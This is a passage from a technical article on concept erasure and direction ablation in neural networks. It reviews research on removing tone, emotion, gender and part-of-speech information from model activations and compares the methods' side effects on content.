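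Of all the edits that meet the condition, LEACE (short for "least-squares concept erasure") makes the smallest mean squared change to the activation vectors. It has three steps:

1. Whiten: subtract the average vector, then stretch and squeeze the space until the activation vectors vary equally in all directions.
2. Project: remove the directions that correlate with the concept, at right angles.
3. Unwhiten: undo the stretching and add the average back.

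The edited vector is **x** − **W**⁺**PW**(**x** − **μ**), where **μ** is the average vector, **W** is the whitening matrix, **W**⁺ is its inverse (or pseudoinverse if it has no inverse), and **P** projects onto the whitened directions that correlate with the concept.

The "happy" and "cat" vectors, which are 60° apart, illustrate why whitening is useful. Let *t* be 1 for happy texts and −1 for angry ones, let *c* be 1 for cats and −1 for taxes, and let all four combinations be equally common. The activation vector is *t*(1, 0) + *c*(1/2, √3/2). Whitening turns the two directions into (0.97, −0.26) and (0.26, 0.97), which are at right angles. The projection can then remove "happy" without changing "cat", and unwhitening restores the original "cat" vector. The table compares this method with ordinary directional ablation along the "happy" vector.

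| Text | Original | After LEACE | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, about cats | (1.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0.87) |
| Angry, about cats | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0.87) |
| Happy, about taxes | (0.5, −0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0, −0.87) |
| Angry, about taxes | (−1.5, −0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0, −0.87) |

LEACE subtracts only *t*(1, 0), a mean squared change of 1. Ablation subtracts (*t* + *c*/2)(1, 0), a mean squared change of 1.25, because the "cat" vector partly points in the "happy" direction. Content remains readable after both edits, but ablation weakens it. A neuron in the next layer that projects onto the "cat" vector receives *c* after LEACE and only 0.75*c* after ablation.

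LEACE is an oblique projection. Like ablation, it moves each point parallel to the "happy" vector, but the points land on the line through the "cat" vector instead of the line perpendicular to "happy". The theorem determines only which direction must be removed, so LEACE can differ from ablation in where the points land. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove that ablating the difference between two averages is the same as LEACE when the activation vectors are centred and whitened. Otherwise, ablation can move the vectors further than necessary.

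LEACE adds the average back, so it gives every text the average tone of the texts used to fit the edit. If 90% of those texts were happy, every edited vector would contain 0.8 times the "happy" vector, and a later layer might treat all the texts as fairly happy. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods of explaining language models, restricts LEACE to a task about diseases, where zero means that a symptom is absent. It calls erasure ill-defined for concepts such as gender and occupation, where a change replaces one value with another. Happy and angry are like this too, since the midpoint between them need not be calm. For such cases, Gaintseva and colleagues offer an alternative that subtracts twice as much as LEACE. In the example, this turns the vector for an angry text about cats into the one for a happy text about cats.

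### When tone and content go together

In that example, tone and content were independent. Suppose instead that three quarters of happy texts are about cats and three quarters of angry texts are about taxes, which gives *t* and *c* a correlation of 0.5. The average happy vector now contains half of the "cat" vector, so LEACE has to remove that half along with the tone vector. This leaves (*c* − 0.5*t*)(1/2, √3/2). The content reading changes from *c* to *c* − 0.5*t*, and its variance falls from 1 to 0.75.

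This loss comes from correlation in the data, not from shared neurons. If one neuron held only *t* and another only *c*, LEACE would set the first to zero and turn the second into *c* − 0.5*t*, so the loss would be the same. In the earlier layer of four neurons, every neuron mixes tone and content, but LEACE removes no content as long as the two are uncorrelated. In general, when tone and content have correlation *ρ*, the content reading loses a fraction *ρ*² of its variance.

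With only two subjects, a threshold at zero can still separate cats from taxes, because *c* − 0.5*t* has the same sign as *c*. If tone and content vary continuously, the lost quarter may be impossible to recover. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege et al., 2025) also requires the edit to preserve the covariance between the activation vectors and a chosen task. In this example, that edit would multiply *c* − 0.5*t* by 4/3, which restores the signal's strength for later layers but not the missing information.

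### Gender and grammar

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on properties other than tone. They used the 2018 language model BERT to turn short biographies into vectors and erased the person's gender from the vectors. Afterward, linear classifiers could do no better than guess the gender. The accuracy of a linear classifier that chose the person's profession from 28 options fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, then rose to 78.1% after retraining on the edited vectors.

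Gender and profession are correlated, so some loss was to be expected even if BERT stored them separately. The edit also made the classifier fairer. The typical gap between how often it recognised women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, though retraining raised it to 0.158.

Another test tried to erase information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT's representations. With 18 categories, LEACE removed 17 of the 768 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 in twenty rounds. After INLP, linear classifiers could still predict the part of speech better than by always choosing the most common one. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses this information. LEACE hardly affected BERT's predictions of missing words before layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11, whereas the harm from INLP peaked at layer 6. Because INLP removed nearly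 half of the dimensions, the harm it caused is weak evidence about how BERT uses parts of speech.

After an edit at one layer, later layers can recompute the erased property from the surrounding words. Belrose and colleagues therefore also applied LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the edit for the first layer, ran the edited vectors through that layer, fitted the next edit to the result, and so on. The table shows how well several models predicted text after scrubbing, in bits per byte, where lower is better.

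| Model | No edit | Random directions removed | Parts of speech scrubbed | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose by about one bit per byte, so the probability the model gave to each byte of the actual text roughly halved. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference.

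This shows that the models rely on parts of speech, but it doesn't prove that grammar is entangled with everything else in the network. After "the", a noun is far more likely than a verb, so a model that can't tell them apart will predict badly even if it stores parts of speech in separate neurons. Similarly, in the overdose example, removing the alarm changed the model's decision but left the content intact.

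The size of the effect is also uncertain. An older erasure method that removes linear information equally well but makes larger edits raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24, more than doubling the apparent effect. Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse than guessing from word frequencies, which a model that had lost only its grammar should still be able to do. Some of the damage probably occurs because scrubbing produces activation vectors unlike any the later layers received in training. The random control matched the number of directions removed but not how much the activation vectors vary along them, so it may have disrupted the models too little.

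A test for entanglement has to check something that doesn't depend on the erased property. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) erased syntax from a translation model, then tested it on translating single content words from English to Japanese, which requires no syntax. Performance fell only slightly.

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) describes a closer parallel to tone and content, because language, like tone, is a way of expressing a message. Some models' vectors for whole documents reflect language or source as well as subject. For example, summaries of Swiss court cases formed one cluster for German and another for French. LEACE removed the linear trace of language and merged the clusters. Erasing language or source left enough of the content intact that performance never fell on the tasks tested.

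### What non-linear classifiers can still find

Two groups of vectors can have the same average and still differ. For example, the vectors for joyful texts could be more spread out around that average than those for angry texts, and a non-linear classifier could then tell many of them apart. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase attributes from four image models' vectors for photographs of faces, then tested whether classifiers could recover those attributes from new photographs. Linear classifiers scored 0.54 to 0.55 on the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5, and small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

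Some researchers have therefore tried to defeat non-linear classifiers as well. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, still used a projection, but chose it to make the whole distribution of the vectors, not just the average, as similar as possible across groups. On the BERT biographies, they had to cut the vectors from 768 dimensions to 150 to bring a non-linear gender classifier close to guessing. Accuracy on professions fell from 80.0% to 65.5%, a much larger drop than linear erasure caused.

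In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) replaced the projection with a series of small neural networks. Each network reduces a measure of statistical dependence between the vectors and the unwanted concept, while preserving dependence on the original vectors. A supervised version also preserves dependence on the labels of a task such as naming the profession. The method brought non-linear classifiers to about chance level on all the datasets, while earlier methods left them 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

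The loss of accuracy on professions after erasing gender depended on the model. It was about the same for GPT-2 as for BERT and smaller for a Llama model with one billion parameters. For a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters, the supervised version removed gender with only a mild loss. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss reflects what each model has learned, not a necessary link between gender and profession. This counts against the idea that sharing neurons causes a fixed loss of accuracy. However, the Llama and DeepSeek models also have longer vectors, with 2,048 and 4,096 dimensions, which may have made it easier to remove gender without losing accuracy.

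Erasing dialect did more harm to predictions of sentiment when Akbari and colleagues skewed the data, making 80% of the happy tweets African-American English and 80% of the sad ones Standard American English. They attribute this to biased estimates of the dependence. The correlation itself would also contribute, since an 80 to 20 skew corresponds to a correlation of 0.6, at which even LEACE would remove 36% of the variance in the sentiment reading.

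In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train two networks together. An encoder turns the activation vector into a new vector, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the original from the new vector and the label of the erased concept. Since the decoder receives the label separately, the new vector must contain everything except the concept. A penalty on statistical dependence between the new vector and the concept trains the encoder to leave the concept out.

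Simai and colleagues prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the new vector is independent of the concept, the new vector keeps all the other information in the original. No classifier, however complex, can then recover the concept from the new vector. The proof assumes that the other information is independent of the concept, and they acknowledge that otherwise no method can fully erase the concept and fully preserve the rest. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the perfect solution.

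Their method still reduced the drawback considerably. The table gives approximate results for the BERT biographies. Its Obliviator figures come from Simai and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99% | 80% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 150 dimensions | 56% | 66% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | 56% | 61% |
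| Simai and colleagues, without profession labels | 56% | 74% |

All the methods edit vectors from the same model, so much of the damage done by the weaker methods must come from the methods themselves. The content lost after erasure is at most an upper limit on how tightly the network binds content and the erased property.

Successful non-linear erasure doesn't prove linear separability either. In the two-neuron code, no linear probe can read the tone, but discarding the second neuron removes the tone completely and keeps the content, which is in the first. An eraser that uses more than averages could find this edit. Tone can therefore be non-linearly entangled with content and still be removable without losing content.

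### Tone that survives within a subject

LEACE can also leave a linear trace of tone that appears only within a single subject. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the content reading after erasure is *c* − 0.5*t*. This is 0.5 for happy texts about cats and 1.5 for angry ones. For texts about taxes, it is −1.5 for happy ones and −0.5 for angry ones. A linear probe for tone fitted to all the texts would give a constant answer, but anyone who knows a text's subject can read its tone perfectly with a single threshold.

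He and colleagues prove that when tone and subject are associated, linearly erasing tone must leave a difference between happy and angry texts within at least one subject, unless it also removes the linear signal for subject. For example, if happy texts are more often about cats, a reading that is higher for cats would normally be higher on average for happy texts. Linear guardedness requires the averages for happy and angry texts to be equal, so within at least one subject, happy texts must score lower than angry ones to make up the difference.

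The remedy is to erase only the differences in tone within each subject. In the example, this leaves *c*(1, 0.87). The content probe again returns all of *c*, and the tone probe returns 0.5*c*, which is the average tone of texts on that subject and contains nothing about the individual text.

He and colleagues tried both approaches on chest X-rays, where a tube in the chest often accompanies a collapsed lung. They used each approach to remove information about the tube. Linear classifiers scored 0.907 at detecting the collapsed lung before erasure, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after erasure within each diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, classifiers detected the tube about equally well after either edit, scoring 0.77, compared with 0.87 before. LEACE therefore removed much of the linear signal for the diagnosis without hiding the tube any better. A neural network's score for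 detecting the collapsed lung fell by only 0.021 after LEACE, so most of the information about the diagnosis remained in a form that linear classifiers couldn't use.

The advantage depends on a strong association between the attributes. On photographs of faces, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, the improvement across all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

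Leakage within a subject can occur even when tone and subject are unrelated, so it can be used to test whether tone has the same direction across subjects. He and colleagues show that LEACE leaves a linear trace in at least one group whenever the concept moves the vectors in different directions in the two groups. If anger about cats and anger about taxes had different directions, LEACE would remove only a combination of them, and probes trained on one subject at a time could still detect some anger. If the directions were the same, no linear trace would remain. With a balanced set of texts, a researcher could erase tone once across all subjects and then look for it within each. The two-neuron code would fail this test completely, because joy moves its second neuron up for cats and down for taxes.

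### Erasing tone itself

LEACE hides a concept from linear probes however the network stores it, at least on the texts used to fit the edit. Its success on tone would therefore prove nothing about whether tone is separable from content. It would also work on the pentagon, where it amounts to ablation and leaves only one dimension for four kinds of content. A test of separability should measure how well content survives, whether tone can still be detected among texts on the same subject, and whether a non-linear classifier predicts tone better than a guess from the content would. If a linear probe could detect the tone before the edit, good results on all three measures would be strong evidence that tone is separable at that layer, but they wouldn't show that the model reaches the same conclusions without it.

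No published experiment seems to have run this test on tone. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closest. It used LEACE to erase sentiment from BERT, one layer at a time, with labels from film reviews. This reduced the distances between the vectors for pairs of nearly identical sentences by 2.6% at layer 3 and 7.2% at layer 9, while random edits of matching size changed them by less than 1%. In 8 of 11 checks, erasing sentiment and two other concepts affected only the intended abilities. The erased direction evidently carried something that the model represents, and the damage was fairly specific. But the sentiment of a film review is partly a verdict on the film, so this experiment removed some content by design.

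The experiments on tweets instead erased dialect and kept sentiment, the difference between happy and sad. Saillenfest and Lemberger's projection lowered accuracy on sentiment from 75.8% to 70.2%, while two older non-linear methods lowered it only to 73.9%. Akbari and colleagues' method preserved sentiment with minimal loss when it had the sentiment labels. Tone can therefore survive the removal of another property of the text, though dialect, like tone, is more about how people say something than what they say.

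Simai and colleagues came closer to changing the tone of a model's own writing. They used their decoder to move the activation vectors of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, from "toxic" towards "non-toxic" while the model continued a set of prompts. The average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074, and the similarity between prompt and continuation fell from 0.387 to 0.352. A stronger edit reduced toxicity to 0.018 and similarity to 0.263. The drift in topic could be a side effect of the edit, or it could be part of the task, because a polite continuation of an insulting prompt has to say something different.

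## What happens when a tone direction is removed

Most of the erasure experiments tested a separate classifier on the edited vectors. A researcher can also remove a direction while a language model runs and see whether the model itself does worse. Tigges and colleagues did this for sentiment in 2023, using GPT-2 and Pythia models that are small by today's standards.

### Five routes to one direction

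"Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models" uses made-up film reviews that either call a movie "incredible" and say the writer "enjoyed" it, or have negative words in both places. It derives a sentiment direction from the activation vectors at the adjective in five ways. The simplest subtracts the average negative vector from the average positive one. Another uses the direction learned by a linear probe. Two methods ignore the labels: one splits the vectors into two clusters and takes the direction between their centres, and the other takes the direction of greatest variation. The last, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that swapping values along it changes the model's output as much as possible.

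The five methods evidently found roughly the same direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Nine of the ten pairs of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.79, and the other pair's was 0.73. A random direction had a cosine similarity below 0.03 with each of the five. In this layer, though, that direction may reflect little more than the meanings of single adjectives.

Tigges and colleagues used directional patching to find out whether a model relies on the direction. They ran the model on a positive review and a matching negative one, then replaced one review's projection onto the direction with the other's. If **h** and **h**′ are the two activation vectors and **v** has length 1, patching gives **h** + (**h**′ · **v** − **h** · **v**)**v**. With the earlier direction (0.6, 0.8), a joyful token at (2, 1) has a projection of 2, and another token at (1, −2) has a projection of −1. Patching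 moves the joyful token to (0.2, −1.4), where its projection is −1. The part of the vector at right angles to the direction stays the same. Patching uses a projection from a real text, whereas ablation sets the projection to zero, a value the model may never produce.

In Pythia-1.4b, patching along the direction found by distributed alignment search reversed the model's prediction for every made-up review and for 53.5% of phrases from real reviews. The other four directions reversed 73% to 86% of predictions for the made-up reviews but only 12% to 17% for the real phrases. A random direction reversed almost none.

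### Sentiment stored at commas

The sentiment that models gather at punctuation considerably affects their predictions. In one test, John loves parties, Mark hates them, both receive an invitation, and Pythia-2.8b has to predict how John feels. Tigges and colleagues swapped in activations from a version with the opposite preferences, while keeping the attention weights between tokens fixed. Swapping the whole phrase about parties, including its comma, reduced the gap between the scores for "excited" and "nervous" by 75%. Swapping only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and swapping only the commas reduced it by 37%. When 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed the phrase, swapping the full stop at its end had a slightly larger effect than swapping the phrase itself.

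A further test used real film reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and every layer lowered accuracy to 62%. Since guessing gives 50%, the model lost 38 of the 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the total drop. Removing random directions lowered it by less than 1%.

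In the same experiment, Tigges and colleagues also replaced the entire activation vector at each comma with an average comma vector. Accuracy fell by 19 points, hardly more than when they removed only the tone direction. Almost everything the commas contributed to this task therefore seems to lie along that direction.

Hollowell proposes testing the emotion vectors in Gemma in a similar way, by ablating them only at punctuation and similar positions and checking whether the emotion reading for the whole passage remains.

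### Necessity and selectivity

Removing a tone direction can test both necessity, which is whether the model gets worse at tasks that depend on tone, and selectivity, which is whether it does as well as before on everything else. Suppose a model reads "The total comes to 42 bloody euros" with the anger direction removed. The direction was necessary if the model can no longer tell that the sentence is angry, and the removal was selective, at least for this question, if the model can still give the total.

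All three positions on tone and content predict that removing a tone direction will harm judgements of tone, so showing that the direction is necessary for those judgements can't tell us which position is right. The positions differ on what happens to content. Damage to content should be widespread if superposition binds the two, absent if tone is fully separable, and limited to cases where the model uses tone to decide the content if they are coupled only in use.

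Random controls don't measure selectivity either. If removing the sentiment direction harms a model but removing a random direction doesn't, the harm is due to that particular direction. But the sentiment direction might also carry other information that the model needs.

### A valence axis and a probe

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, used about 450 short passages covering eight emotions and a neutral category. Radwan averaged the activation vectors for each category and took the direction along which the nine averages varied most. This direction is a valence axis, running from unpleasant to pleasant, and Radwan found it without labeling text as positive or negative.

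Radwan removed the axis at every layer and every token. The table shows accuracy on film reviews before and after, along with the average loss from removing three random directions one at a time.

| Model | Before | After | Loss (points) | Loss with random directions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 88.0% | 82.5% | 5.5 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | 15.8 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | 37.2 | 0.08 |

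These figures come from linear probes, not from the models' own answers. Radwan trained a probe on each unaltered model's activation vectors and then applied it to the altered model's vectors. Such a probe can fail even when the sentiment is still easy to read.

For example, let *t* be 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. Suppose the activation vector is (10 + *t*, *t*) and the valence axis is the first coordinate. A probe might add the two coordinates and label a review positive if the sum exceeds 10. Positive reviews score 12 and negative ones score 8, so the probe labels them all correctly. Ablation sets the first coordinate to zero, which leaves sums of 1 and −1. The probe now labels every review negative and is right half the time, but a new probe could classify the reviews perfectly from the second coordinate. Ablating random directions would rarely reveal this problem,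 because the average activation vector usually has only a small projection onto them.

Qwen3-8B's accuracy of 50.5% is about what a probe would score by giving every review the same answer. Radwan offers another explanation, that this model represents valence mainly in its last few layers, so no earlier copy survives the removal. But Radwan's layer search found that the axis worked best at layer 31, and the ablation used the axis from layer 23. Adding multiples of the axis also had no measurable effect on the sentiment of Qwen3-8B's text, although it did affect the Llama and Mistral models. The 37-point loss is therefore weak evidence that Qwen3-8B itself needs the axis to judge sentiment.

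### Matching the size of the change

Khan and colleagues instead looked at which answer, "positive" or "negative", the model gave the higher probability, in two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. From Reddit comments labelled with eight emotions, they computed a vector for each emotion by subtracting the average of the other seven. The eight vectors add up to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. They removed this whole emotion space at a single layer, and only at the tokens of the text itself.

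On tweets, this lowered accuracy from about 87% to 78% in both models, a drop of 9.3 points in the smaller and 9.7 in the larger. On film reviews, accuracy fell by 1.5 and 4.2 points, respectively. Removing seven random dimensions lowered accuracy on tweets by less than a point.

That comparison favours the emotion directions, because activation vectors extend much further along them than along random ones. Removing the emotion space changed the activation vectors by 4.7% of their squared length in the smaller model and 8.1% in the larger, while removing random dimensions changed them by 0.8% and 0.35%.

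Khan and colleagues therefore subtracted only a fraction β of the emotion component from each text, chosen to make the change as large as that from removing a random space. Averaged over 50 random spaces, removing emotion still reduced accuracy on tweets more than random removal did, by 2.39 points in the smaller model and 1.10 in the larger. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

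The squared size of the change is proportional to β², so the averages imply that β was typically around 0.4 in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger. Most of the emotion component stayed in place, so these small numbers don't mean that the model barely uses the emotion space. The result shows that a change along the emotion directions does more harm on tweets than a random change of the same size. To judge full removal, one could compare it with removing enough random dimensions to cause an equally large disturbance, about 42 of the 896 dimensions in the smaller model and 166 of the 2,048 in the larger.

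The harm may also come from losing information other than emotion. The emotion space contained 41% to 67% of the squared length of a sentiment direction that Khan and colleagues fitted separately, compared with about 1% or less for random spaces. This overlap could explain part of the loss, and the part of the sentiment direction outside the emotion space could explain why the models still did fairly well. Some of the loss also came from variation that emotional text shares with neutral text. When the researchers first removed the main direction of variation in neutral text from the emotion vectors, the larger model's loss from full removal fell from 4.17 points to 0.33 on film reviews, but only from 9.67 to 7.00 on tweets.

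The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison of their losses.

| Study | What they removed | Where | What judged the sentiment | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | One trained direction | Every layer and token | The model | 38 points |
| Radwan | One valence axis | Every layer and token | A probe fitted before removal | 5.5 to 37.2 points |
| Khan and colleagues, full removal | Up to seven emotion dimensions | One layer, text tokens only | The model | 9.3 and 9.7 points on tweets, 1.5 and 4.2 on film reviews |
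| Khan and colleagues, matched removal | A fraction of the same component | One layer, text tokens only | The model | 2.39 and 1.10 points more than random on tweets, 0.66 and 0.57 on film reviews |

The experiment on Pythia is the best evidence that a model relies heavily on one sentiment direction, although it tested only one old model, on reviews the model had classified correctly. At least for tweets, Khan and colleagues still find some reliance after controlling for the size of the change. Experiments that edit a single layer may underestimate this reliance, because later layers can restore the sentiment.

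### Switching off single emotions

In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) looked for the parts of a model that matter for each of six emotions. They asked seven models to name the emotion in people's accounts of their own experiences. Using sparse autoencoders, they found an average of about three features per layer for each emotion and switched them off one layer at a time.

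In Gemma-2-9B, switching off the earliest emotion features changed fewer than 20% of the labels that had been correct, while switching off those in the final layers changed up to about 80%. Across the models, fear depended most on its features and disgust least. Disgust and anger shared the most features, with an average overlap of 12%, so any two emotions had mostly different features. This suggests some selectivity between emotions.

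Shu and colleagues selected these features for their effect on the score of the emotion's label and switched them off at the last token before the answer. Switching them off close to the output may suppress the word "fear" without affecting whether the model detects fear in the text.

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports an experiment that switched off neurons instead of removing a direction. Switching off the two to four most important neurons in each layer sharply lowered the model's internal emotion reading, and switching off 128 lowered it only slightly more. A distributed representation can evidently depend much more on some neurons than on others. The experiment measured only the internal reading, so it is not evidence that any task depends on these neurons.

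### Why removal at the last layer can fail

These studies of necessity cover thirteen models, including those that Radwan tested with a probe. There is far less evidence on selectivity. Tigges and colleagues, Radwan, and Khan and colleagues measured only sentiment after removing their directions. Shu and colleagues found that rescaling emotion features left the prediction of ordinary text largely unchanged, but rescaling is a milder edit than switching the features off. The earlier experiment that erased sentiment from BERT comes closer to testing selectivity, and it found mostly specific effects.

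In the best-known precedent for removing a direction, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a chat model's refusals depend largely on a single direction. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) tested whether emotions also depend largely on a single direction, and measured how removing it affected other text. They edited the activation vector only after the last layer, where the effect of ablation can be calculated exactly.

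After the last layer, the model only rescales the vector **h** and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives each token in its vocabulary a score. Suppose **u** is the direction to remove, and **f** is the list of scores that the matrix gives for **u**. Removing (**h** · **u**)**u** from the vector subtracts (**h** · **u**)**f** from the scores, apart from a rescaling that doesn't change which token scores highest. So ablation at the last layer changes the scores by the same list each time, multiplied by the current vector's projection onto **u**. In several models, the words whose scores fall most when the happiness direction is removed include "joyful" and "delighted".

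Removing a direction leaves a text's activation vector unchanged only if the vector's projection onto that direction is zero. But activation vectors at the last layer cluster around a common vector far from zero, and an emotion direction may partly point along it. Suppose the activation vectors of happy texts average (11, 1) and those of texts with other emotions average (10, 0). The difference is (1, 1), which gives a happiness direction of (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to unit length. The average projection onto this direction is 8.5 for happy texts and 7.1 for the others, so removing it changes the others almost as much.

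If the adjustment is large compared with the differences between the model's own token scores, the same few tokens score highest at every step and the text becomes repetitive. The overlap can also make the edit too weak, because less of the direction represents what distinguishes the emotion.

Dang and Ngo's remedy, centered ablation, removes the common vector's component from the direction before ablating it. In the example, the direction becomes (0, 1). Other texts then have a projection of 0, so ablation doesn't change them, while happy texts have a projection of 1. LEACE deals with the same problem by measuring projections from the average vector instead of from zero.

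### What removing one emotion does to other text

Dang and Ngo applied both methods to happiness, sadness, anger and fear in eight models. They computed each direction from stories that implied an emotion without naming it, using stories about the other three emotions for contrast. They then measured how often removing an emotion changed the most likely next token. The table gives the range over the 32 combinations of model and emotion, with the average in brackets.

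| Method | Stories with the removed emotion | Stories with other emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ablation | 7% to 31% (16%) | 5% to 37% (15%) |
| Centered ablation | 5% to 15% (10%) | 3% to 13% (8%) |

Ordinary ablation changed stories about other emotions almost as often as the stories it was meant to change. Centering roughly halved these side effects, but it also weakened the intended effect. By this measure, neither method is very selective even between emotions.

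Centered ablation had little effect on the tone of newly written stories. Across three models and for happiness, sadness and fear, it reduced the number of emotion words by 24%, but the share of stories in which a judging model detected the emotion fell by only 3.6 percentage points. Dang and Ngo also subtracted three times the component, leaving a component twice as large in the opposite direction. Emotion words then fell by 60% and detection of the emotion by 19 percentage points, but more than half of the answers to unrelated instructions changed substantially.

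At the same strength, ordinary ablation caused up to 55% of the stories in one setting to collapse, and Gemma-2-9B began to repeat emotion words. Removing an emotion can add its vocabulary because, in the formula, subtracting a negative projection raises the scores of those words.

An answer's wording can change while its information stays the same. Dang and Ngo counted an answer to an unrelated instruction as rewritten if less than half of it matched the original by a measure of textual similarity, so a good paraphrase could count. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a direction linked to a model's tendency to derail changed the wording of every reply, including those that had not derailed before. To test whether content survives, researchers have to compare the information in the answers, for example whether the bill still comes to 42 euros.

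Anger shows that a direction can capture one way of expressing a tone rather than the tone in general. In all eight models, the tokens that lost most from removing the anger direction were mainly closing quotation marks and similar punctuation, because the angry characters in these stories tended to shout. Removing the direction took out the dialogue, and the narration expressed the anger instead. Even when three times the component was subtracted, the share of stories judged angry fell by at most five percentage points in the three models tested, and in Qwen2.5-7B the rate of anger words rose from 1.56 to 2.51 per hundred words.

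The location of the edit may explain much of this. Ablation after the last layer affects only the choice of the next token, so the earlier layers still process the story's anger. A model that can't end a line of dialogue with an exclamation mark can still convey anger by describing a slammed door. Dang and Ngo conclude that the method can remove behaviour decided at a few tokens but only weakens behaviour spread across a text, such as emotional tone. Their results don't show that removing anger at an earlier layer would fail or that it would damage content.

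## How much superposed features disturb one another in real models

When Dang and Ngo removed the direction for one emotion, stories about other emotions changed too. Such side effects can occur whenever two directions overlap. Their severity depends on how much directions overlap in real models, and the right remedy depends on why they overlap.

### Accidental and meaningful overlap

Packing more features into a network than it has dimensions leaves small, accidental overlaps between unrelated features, such as joy and file formats. Meaningful overlap arises between features that tend to occur together, such as joy and good news.

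Accidental overlaps between feature directions can be very small. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) cites a lower limit on the average squared cosine between directions. For 65,536 features in the 2,304 dimensions of the small model Gemma 2 2B, this limit implies a typical cosine of at least 0.02, and random directions come very close to that. If 20 such features are active at equal strength and their overlaps with another feature have random signs, they typically shift that feature's reading by about 0.09, where 1 is the reading at full strength. A single active feature with a cosine of 0.3 shifts the reading by more, 0.3.

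### Interference that helps

Networks have a reason to let related features overlap. In the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained to compress lists of words, the reading for word *i*, before the ReLU, is

|**w**ᵢ|² *f*ᵢ + Σ (**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ) *f*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ,

where *f*ᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not, **w**ᵢ is the word's direction, *b*ᵢ is a bias, and the sum runs over all other words *j*. The sum is the interference. In the pentagon it was noise that the network had to filter out. But if two words often occur together, the presence of one is evidence for the other, and a positive overlap makes the readings more accurate on average.

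For example, suppose a network has one dimension left for two features, the tone *t* (1 for joyful, −1 for angry) and the news *g* (1 for good, −1 for bad). If it stores both along the same direction, each with a length of 0.71, the reading for each is (*t* + *g*)/2. When tone and news match, the reading is exactly right, even though half of it is interference from the other feature. When they don't match, the reading is 0. If they match in 90% of texts, the mean squared error is 0.1 for each feature, or 0.2 in total. Using the dimension for tone alone would give a perfect reading of tone but lose the news, for a total error of 1. If tone and news were unrelated, they would match in only half of the texts, and sharing the dimension would also give a total error of 1, no better than storing tone alone.

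Sharing dimensions also requires smaller weights. To store 10,000 words separately and filter out the noise, the network needs a direction of length about 1 for each word, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. If the words share 800 dimensions the way tone and news share one, the total is only 800. This is why a training penalty on large weights led to more overlap between related words.

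The network relied heavily on other words to detect "Beatles". It barely detected the word when it was the only one on the list. On lists from real text, the network's readings explained more than half of the variation in whether "Beatles" was present. The other words improved the reading in 81% of the texts that contained it. The bias and the ReLU suppressed most false alarms in texts that contained related words but not "Beatles".

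Prieto and colleagues call a feature non-linearly superposed if a non-linear decoder can recover it within a set tolerance but no linear decoder can. In a network with 800 dimensions, they required a decoder to explain at least half of a word's variation. The 522 most frequent words met this threshold with a linear decoder, and another 4,073 needed a non-linear one. The names of the months overlapped, yet a linear decoder explained 98% of their variation.

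The non-linear decoder here is again a fixed projection followed by a bias and a ReLU, so the 4,073 words are not entangled with the subject of the text. If frequency matters in the same way in language models, tone should be a feature that a linear decoder can read, because nearly every text has some tone. But these networks handled only lists of words, and the experiment did not involve tone. Nor did a second experiment, in which Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters of related words in a two-layer transformer they had trained to report which words had appeared so far.

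### Steering one feature and moving another

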